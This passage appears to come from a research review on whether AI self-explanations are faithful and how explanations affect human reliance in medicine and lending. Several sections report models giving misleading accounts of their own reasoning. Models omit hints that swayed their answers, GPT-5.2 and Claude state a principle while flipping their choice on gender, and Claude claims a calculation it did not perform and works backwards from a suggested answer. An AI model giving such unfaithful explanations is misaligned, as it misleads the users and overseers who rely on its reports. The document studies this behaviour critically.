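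These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their final answers. The keyword count cannot establish that, because it includes reasoning that mentions a hint and then dismisses it, and because short final answers omit most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

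Hint tests can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that it is correct. If removing the hint changes the answer and the explanation does not mention the hint, the explanation has left out a cause. If the explanation does mention the hint, the rest of it may still be wrong. Training a model to pass hint tests may also do little to improve its explanations on ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint questions but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

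### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because better models are harder to sway with a planted hint. They propose testing instead whether reading a model's explanation makes someone better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if the explanation describes how the model decides.

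Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the first model's answer, and then the details of a similar patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues compare the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

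If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations have added 6 of a possible 20 points, so the normalised gain is 30%. The same 6 points would be a gain of 15% if accuracy had started at 60%. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors. Outside the traffic dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from the real data and differed in at most two features. Using real cases avoids the impossible people that SHAP can create when it mixes records.

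| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. The lowest and highest gains, both in the table, came from small models. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

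The gain differed greatly between subjects, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas. In the traffic dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse. Predictors made 30% more errors after reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations than before, a gain of −30.4%.

The gain also depends on the reader. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 or 12, because the stronger ones had guessed better to begin with. All five were language models, so the figures do not measure how much a doctor or a loan applicant would gain. Hong and Roth (2026) asked both people and models the same kind of question in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe their results as positive.

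### Explanations from other models

Part of the gain might come from any explanation that makes the first answer look well founded, whoever wrote it. Without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. When the answer had stayed the same, one of them wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every model family, from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, with the other three in between. Models therefore explain their own answers slightly better than other models do, even when the other model is stronger.

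One employee's case shows how a model's own explanation can be more useful than another model's for predicting its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay for someone of her age and education. In a second version of the case, where she had a higher degree and had stayed three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet again predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these second answers right when given the model's own explanation of its first answer, and wrong when given the other model's.

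Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that outside observers lack. But the outsiders' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model. The rest need not come from self-inspection. If training made a model weigh length of service heavily, the model may use it in decisions and also mention it in explanations, without drawing on any record of the decision it is explaining.

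### Explanations that mislead every reader

For 5% to 15% of explanations, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, all five predictors got the next answer wrong. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the commercial models in the published comparison. This slightly overstates how often explanations mislead, since it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation.

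The main example is a dilemma about a self-driving car. If the car continues ahead, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the number of deaths was the same either way, and that a car should not actively steer into pedestrians when it has an alternative.

The researchers then swapped only the genders, so the women were in the car and the men were crossing. GPT-5.2 should have continued again under the principle it had just given, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and made the same reversal, so both models chose the outcome in which the men died in both versions.

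A reader of either explanation would think the model had applied a rule about action and inaction, even though the two versions differed only in who was male. However, each model answered each version only once, and models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Running both versions many times would show whether gender reliably decides the answer or the model chooses almost at random. Either way, the explanation would be misleading, because it presents the choice as the result of a principle.

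In an example closer to a lending decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000 in 1994, and called her occupation the dominant factor. It reversed the prediction when she was described as black and divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the whole income dataset, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. So the explanations do not seem to have routinely concealed the use of protected characteristics, though they could still mislead a person in a case like this one.

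Randomness accounts for some of the failures. Mayne and colleagues estimate that a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%, because the model's answers vary. Qwen's own explanations achieved 36%, leaving a gap of 42 percentage points that randomness does not explain.

### Testing a stated reason

An explanation that successfully predicts a model's behaviour is faithful to that behaviour, but it may not describe the internal computation. Faithfulness to behaviour is enough for many purposes. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses predictive value as a training goal, gives the example of a model that explains that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor knows exactly which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones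 it will answer.

Anyone who can run the model can also test a particular reason. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a program that finds an odd response, proposes causes, edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but with a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the program renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused it. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

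A bank could check a letter that attributes an applicant's loan refusal to her low savings by raising the balance in her file and running the model 30 times. If the model still refuses her at the same rate, her savings did not decide the outcome.

Systematic versions of this check resemble LIME, and they seem to produce better explanations than asking the model does. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two approaches for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Methods that altered the records and reran the model gave significantly more effective explanations than the model's own account, but used far more computation. Hybrid methods nearly matched their quality with a fraction of the computation.

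Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. Models trained to predict whether a given edit would change their answer got better at it, including on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Training them to write free-form explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour, but misled strong readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

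Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no privileged access to their own behaviour, since each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. A model can therefore learn to predict its own behaviour from the same evidence an outsider would use. This result does not directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who studied free-text explanations from models without special training.

### Stated reasons and internal steps

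Researchers have to look inside a network to compare an explanation with the computation itself. Anthropic did this in a 2025 study of how Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude said that it carried the 1, but internally it had used a different method. Its description misstates the steps but would still pass a test of whether it predicts the model's answer, because both methods give 95. The same would be true for any other sum that the model gets right.

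In the same study, researchers traced reasoning that Claude wrote before its answer. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the internal steps matched the written ones. When it required the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily work out, Claude wrote that it had calculated the value, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. If the user suggested a final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it. For example, if the suggested answer is 4 and the last step is to multiply by 5, Claude can write 0.8 for the cosine and appear to confirm the suggestion.

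The evidence that Claude worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it did no calculation, because the researchers could see the backward reasoning in the network's activity, but their partial tracing could have missed a calculation. They also needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody can yet routinely check a bank's letters this way.

### Training models to report their internal states

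In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe its own internal activity. They first used existing tools to label patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B. For instance, a pattern that appears at the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" gets the label "city names". They then trained a copy of the model to produce the label when given the pattern. On patterns left out of training, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the tools' labels. Reusing the label of the most similar known pattern scored 58.5, and prompting the model without training scored 40.

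Li and colleagues also trained copies of a model to predict what would happen if someone changed an internal value or deleted part of the input. In all three tasks, models generally explained themselves better than other models did, which Li and colleagues count as evidence of privileged access. However, a close relative, Llama-3-8B, described Llama-3.1-8B's internal patterns just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals, which another model can also have. The explainer also learns any mistakes in the interpretability tools' labels, and training changes it, so it is no longer quite the model it describes.

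*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two experiments that seemed to show models detecting their own internal states. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text did equally well, so the task did not require access to that activity. In the other, models had to notice when researchers had tampered with their internal activity. The models could not reliably distinguish this tampering from a manipulated input, which suggests that they had detected only that something was unusual.

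*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It counts a report as introspective only if the report correctly describes the model's internal state, would change if that state changed, and comes from a representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words. The influence must also stay inside the network, so a model that rereads its own odd output and infers that something is wrong does not qualify. The researchers altered hidden activity while leaving the visible text the same, and found that the models' reports depended on the alteration. This is good evidence that some reports have an internal cause, but it concerns states that the researchers introduced, not a model's reasons for an ordinary decision.

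A model may not report information about its internal state even when that information is present. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers induced an internal state that they identify with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the answer forms. With training, the model learned to name the state without error. But when researchers simply asked about it, in many different ways, the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, except in one case where it did so 2.2 percentage points more often.

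*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) warns against reading too much into a model's success or failure at reporting an artificial state. A model that fails to report a state planted at one place in its network may still have access to states elsewhere, and a correct report is a behaviour that may have a cause other than access to the state. Researchers who plant a state at least know what the correct report would be, but when a model refuses a loan, they have no such answer to compare with its explanation because nobody planted the reason.

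## How explanations change what people believe and decide

A loan officer who reads an explanation of a model's loan refusal may like the explanation, trust the model more, understand the model better, or make a better decision about the applicant. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

Researchers measure satisfaction by asking people whether an explanation is clear or useful. They measure trust by asking how far people would rely on the model, or by watching whether they follow its advice. They test understanding of the model, for example by asking people to predict its answer in a new case. To judge whether a decision is correct, they compare it with the facts, such as whether a biopsy finds cancer.

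*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of a model's predictions from medical images. For each outcome, the table counts only the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians could make sense of the explanations | 33 | 25 |
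| Explanations increased trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Clinicians found the explanations useful | 22 | 20 |
| Explanations improved decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

The last row has the fewest studies and the worst results. In both successful studies, researchers had designed the system to discourage uncritical acceptance. In one of the two studies with a negative result, clinicians accepted the model's classification in 86% of the cases it misclassified.

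The first row mostly reflects ratings of clarity, which are closer to satisfaction than to understanding of the model. One study in the review found that what clinicians understood often differed from what they thought they understood. The counts are only a rough guide, because Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, and the median study had 10 clinicians.

### Why the test must include wrong advice

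Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept every output will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and the two effects can offset each other in a single accuracy figure.

Suppose a model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. She can only approve or deny each loan, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision, and she gets 64 + 10 = 74 right. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, and gets 72 + 4 = 76 right. Her accuracy rises, but she catches only 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10.

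In general,

accuracy = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *r*

where *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, *a* is how often the reader accepts its right answers, and *r* is how often she corrects its wrong ones. If the economy changes and the model is right only half the time, the same officer will get 55 decisions right with explanations and 65 without.

A study that uses only correct advice can measure *a* but not *r*. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge, so it could not have detected over-reliance.

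People do not always over-rely on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. When a team's first answer was right, the AI misled it only 1.7% of the time, while teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI. But when several AI systems gave the same wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time.

### Finding a planted fault

The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

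"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the image regions that most influenced each prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

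These changes are large, but the sample was small and there was no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the same ten photographs, or become suspicious after being asked the same question twice. The shortcut was also obvious enough that 12 of them suggested it before they saw any explanation. Because every student judged a bad classifier, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made them better judges or only less trusting.

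Another of their experiments did compare the Christianity-or-atheism classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting" with a better version, trained without many of the misleading words. The second version was less accurate on posts held back from training (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions and usually chose the second version. In a further experiment, similar participants marked words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion. Classifiers retrained without those words did better on the web pages, after about 11 minutes of human work for each.

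These tasks are unusually well suited to explanations because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The results were weaker in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, where explanations did not lead unwarned participants to reject the faulty network.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians first worked alone, then with a network's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. Each explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns, and outlined where the network had found them. The network diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two of these features, so the named features were a built-in explanation, but the outlines came from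 GradCAM, a post-hoc method.

The predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. The explanations added very little to this.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Agreement with the network, all cases | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement with the network when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |

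Meanwhile, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. The explanations would have looked successful if only trust and confidence had been measured. Ud Din and colleagues report a similar result for accuracy among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

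A second melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a benefit from explanations. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with predictions alone and then the same images with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant gain of 2.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker in a more controlled setting, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

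Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from the earlier study. The later classifier was more accurate, and it showed only its most confident explanation instead of every feature it had detected. The dermatologists also had only one task, whereas the earlier participants had to rate their confidence and trust as well.

Chance alone may explain the difference between the two studies. Judging by the published averages and P values, a true gain of 1 to 2.5 points would be compatible with both. Part of the later gain could also come from doctors seeing the images twice, because the explanations always came with the second viewing. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors remember few medical images, but their evidence for this comes from radiology.

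### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The first group worked without AI support. The second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model, with little or no explanation. The third saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw its step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

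| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI support | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was medically correct. The model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, so these percentages are based on very few patients.

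Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the list of five, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, so it doesn't explain the difference between those two groups.

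Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason this way also changed its diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which the model's output was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison excludes cases where AI support made a larger difference. The advantage remained when they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that format matters, but weaker evidence that written reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

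The poor result of the list of five is surprising because doctors are taught to consider alternatives in a similar way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see a list of possibilities are less likely to think of one that is missing from it.

### A biased model with a revealing heatmap

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Their 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

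Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

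The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible. Even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model and its heatmaps than with no AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap showed the fault by clearly highlighting bone outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

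The heatmap pointed towards the model's real reason, which was medically implausible, but many participants did not treat it as a warning. This is the reverse of the usual worry about post-hoc explanations. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. The students in the husky study had all studied machine learning, so they were better prepared to ask whether a classifier had learned the wrong thing.

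### Explanations that persuade by their form

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether an adult's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Each participant made 20 decisions with predictions from GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The rest also saw an explanation written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

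Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but people who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations had increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This explains how people could follow a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate.

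Acceptance was highest with neutral explanations and lower with those written to be extremely persuasive, which also made people take longer to decide. A reasonable-sounding explanation may therefore cause more over-reliance than an overtly persuasive one.

The radiologists' responses also suggest that the content of an explanation can matter less than its presence. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% if the reasoning was wrong. The faulty reasoning does not seem to have deterred them, though they may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves.

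A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information. An example is "We refused your application because our assessment did not support approval." If people trust a model as much after reading this as after reading a real explanation, their trust does not depend on the content of the real one.

A stricter version of this test uses false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers showed clinicians a recommended insulin dose with an explanation made by shuffling the features and their contributions. Experts checked that no shuffled item made medical sense, and the clinicians did not know the explanations were false. This design separates the effect of the recommended dose from the effect of the reasons given for it, which a comparison between explained and unexplained predictions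 cannot do. But the study covered only 10 cases, and a doctor may notice a medically absurd reason more easily than an uninformative one.

### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations had very different effects in two kinds of task. In the first experiment, 27 students did puzzles that asked them to choose the shape that completes a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence changed only after the explanation, when it rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

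Two further experiments compared different kinds of support, with 20 people for each. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. "Recovery" is the share of the questions the AI got wrong that the participant answered correctly.

| Task and support | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
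| Puzzles: AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic: AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic: expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal logic: AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people shown written explanations corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers, and people shown probabilities corrected 30 of 80. Correction rates did not differ significantly across the four kinds of AI support in that experiment (*p* = .055), so this gap is not strong evidence that explanations hide errors. The two groups may also have faced different errors, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and a network trained on such puzzles produced the probabilities.

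Low recovery can also occur without over-reliance, because someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer could easily have chosen another wrong one. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, and people without AI help solved only 24.6% of the puzzles.

The verbal questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. On these questions, the AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. People who had explanations were the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Their gain in accuracy over the other groups was large and significant. The evidence that explanations helped people correct wrong answers is less certain, because the paper reports identical test results for this and for accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying error. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

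### What a reader needs in order to benefit

Cohen and colleagues suggest that people could compare an explanation of a verbal argument directly with the question, but had to translate an explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. If so, explanations help when the reader can check them. However, the two experiments also used different AI systems, and the probabilities were less informative on the verbal questions, where the AI was often very confident in wrong answers. It is therefore unclear which difference mattered.

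Other results fit this account. Readers can easily recognise that snow in a photograph or a header word in a newsgroup post is a bad reason for a prediction. In the income task, they could check only whether the explanation described the person's education and marital status correctly, not whether those facts were enough to tell what the person earned. An explanation can pass that check and still support a wrong prediction.

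The biased pneumonia model shows that, to act on a visible fault, a clinician has to know that a highlight outside the lungs may mean the model is using a shortcut, and be willing to discard a prediction she might otherwise have accepted. Training might help, but Jabbour and colleagues did not compare trained clinicians with untrained ones.

The evidence on medical expertise is mixed. In the first melanoma study, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about skin imaging gained the most from explanations. Those who rarely used skin imaging did best with plain predictions and lost the most accuracy with explanations added. The correlation was weak (0.2), and the second study found none. However, the second study measured experience in years, and a dermatologist can work for many years and rarely use skin imaging.

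Explanations also take time to read. Eye tracking in the second melanoma study showed that dermatologists paused on more points on the screen with explanations than without, even when they agreed with the classifier (16.7 against 14.2). The radiologists could take as long as they wanted, so their results may not carry over to a busy ward. Ud Din and colleagues describe one study in which doctors saw AI predictions with heatmaps during real emergency care and did not change their diagnoses. In another study they describe, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer found more detailed explanations harder to understand, did not trust the AI more and made less accurate diagnoses.

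### Few of these studies measured faithfulness

In the first melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing the pixels that the heatmap marked as important with random values and recording how much the network's output changed. This is a removal test, so it has the usual problem that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. It also tests only the marked regions, not whether the clinicians understood what the network had found there.

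In the husky and pneumonia experiments, the researchers had trained the models to have a particular fault, so they knew what the models relied on and could see that the explanations identified the fault. This check is possible only with a planted fault, and it provides little evidence about explanations of the standard model in the pneumonia study, because nobody knew what that model relied on.

Spitzer et al. checked whether GPT-4's explanations were medically correct, but not whether they described how it had reached its diagnoses. Marusich et al. and Cohen et al. did not measure faithfulness either, so their results show how people respond to fluent reasons, whether or not those reasons describe the model. If explanations failed to improve decisions in these experiments, they may have been unfaithful, readers may have been unable to use them, or both.

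## Whether a convincing false explanation is worse than none

A doctor who has no explanation of a model's advice at least knows that she does not understand it. A convincing but false explanation can take away that caution, so that she acts on advice she would otherwise have questioned. Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who believes a false account of why a model predicted reoffending, is in the same position. For the explanation to be worse than none, five things must be true:

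1. The explanation can be false of the model.
2. The reader cannot tell when it is false.
3. It changes what she does.
4. Without it, she would have been more careful or used something better.
5. The resulting errors are grave.

### Where the argument can fail

Attributions, surrogates and self-explanations have all misdescribed models in experiments. The risk of a false explanation disappears when the explanation is the model's own calculation, as with a short list of rules that a court can read in full. It also disappears when someone has checked the claim by running the model, for example to confirm that this applicant would get the loan if the balance were $14,000 and nothing else changed.

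Patients, defendants and loan applicants can seldom run the model, and few receive anything like an explanation card, so they can judge only whether a reason sounds sensible. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that this is a useful check for health records, where every entry has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's weight and blood glucose, a clinician can consider whether they bear on the predicted risk. Cinà and colleagues accept that the check works less well for images, because a highlighted kidney does not show that the network recognised a kidney. But even in health records, weight and glucose would sound sensible whether or not the model used them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites evidence that a model's maker can make its explanations look harmless, so it matters what the supplier of an explanation stands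 to gain from the reader's trust.

The effect of explanations on what people do depends on the setting. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which explanations with no content raised people's reported trust about as much as genuine ones. Greater trust does not necessarily change decisions, however. In the first melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' trust without significantly raising their acceptance of wrong diagnoses, whereas people predicting incomes and course results accepted more wrong predictions when they read explanations.

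In the pneumonia experiment, the biased model misled clinicians whether or not they saw heatmaps. The harm came from the model's advice, so hiding the heatmaps would not have prevented it. Critics often assume, however, that the reader would have done better without the explanation. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, which tests this assumption directly.

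Such a test would still miss harm that occurs earlier, when an organisation decides whether to use a model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that people often rely on post-hoc explanations to restore confidence in models that have proved unstable or unfair in use. If a hospital would otherwise have withdrawn such a model, the explanation has done harm even if it never influences a doctor's decisions.

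How serious an error is depends on the decision. A false account of why a film service recommended a comedy wastes someone's evening at most. Some more serious errors can be corrected, as when a bank reconsiders a loan, but a surgeon can't undo an unnecessary operation. People should be more certain before they act when the possible error is worse.

### An explanation that appears either way

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to follow a model's recommendation to operate. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the model relies on sound grounds, such as the state of the lungs, rather than something like a marker in the corner of the X-ray. If following an unsound model does four times as much harm as following a sound one does good, she is justified in operating only if she is more than 80% sure that the model's grounds are sound.

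The software then shows her a convincing explanation. Her new degree of confidence should be

P(sound | convincing) = *s* · *a* / [ *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b* ]

where *s* is her starting confidence that the model is sound, *a* is how often sound models come with convincing explanations, and *b* is how often unsound models do. Suppose both *a* and *b* are 90%. The formula gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%. The explanation is no evidence at all, and she should not operate.

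However, she thinks that unsound models rarely come with convincing explanations, and puts *b* at 10%. She therefore calculates 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, so the explanation leads her to perform an unjustified operation.

The table shows the outcome if she faces 100 such models, half of which are sound. Following a sound model scores +1, and following an unsound one scores −4.

| | Sound models followed | Unsound models followed | Total |
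|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With explanations, as she expects | 45 | 5 | +25 |
| With explanations, in fact | 45 | 45 | −135 |

She applied the formula correctly, and the harm comes from her wrong estimate of *b*, which is how often unsound models produce explanations that look just as good as those for sound models. The explanations for the 45 sound models could be entirely true, so anyone who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

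When *a* is 90%, a convincing explanation would justify operating only if *b* were below 22.5%. Researchers can estimate *b* only from models they know to be unsound, such as networks with scrambled weights or planted shortcuts. Guided Backpropagation produced very similar maps for a trained network and a scrambled one, so a reader who took its maps as evidence that a network's reasons were sound would be in nearly the same position as the doctor.

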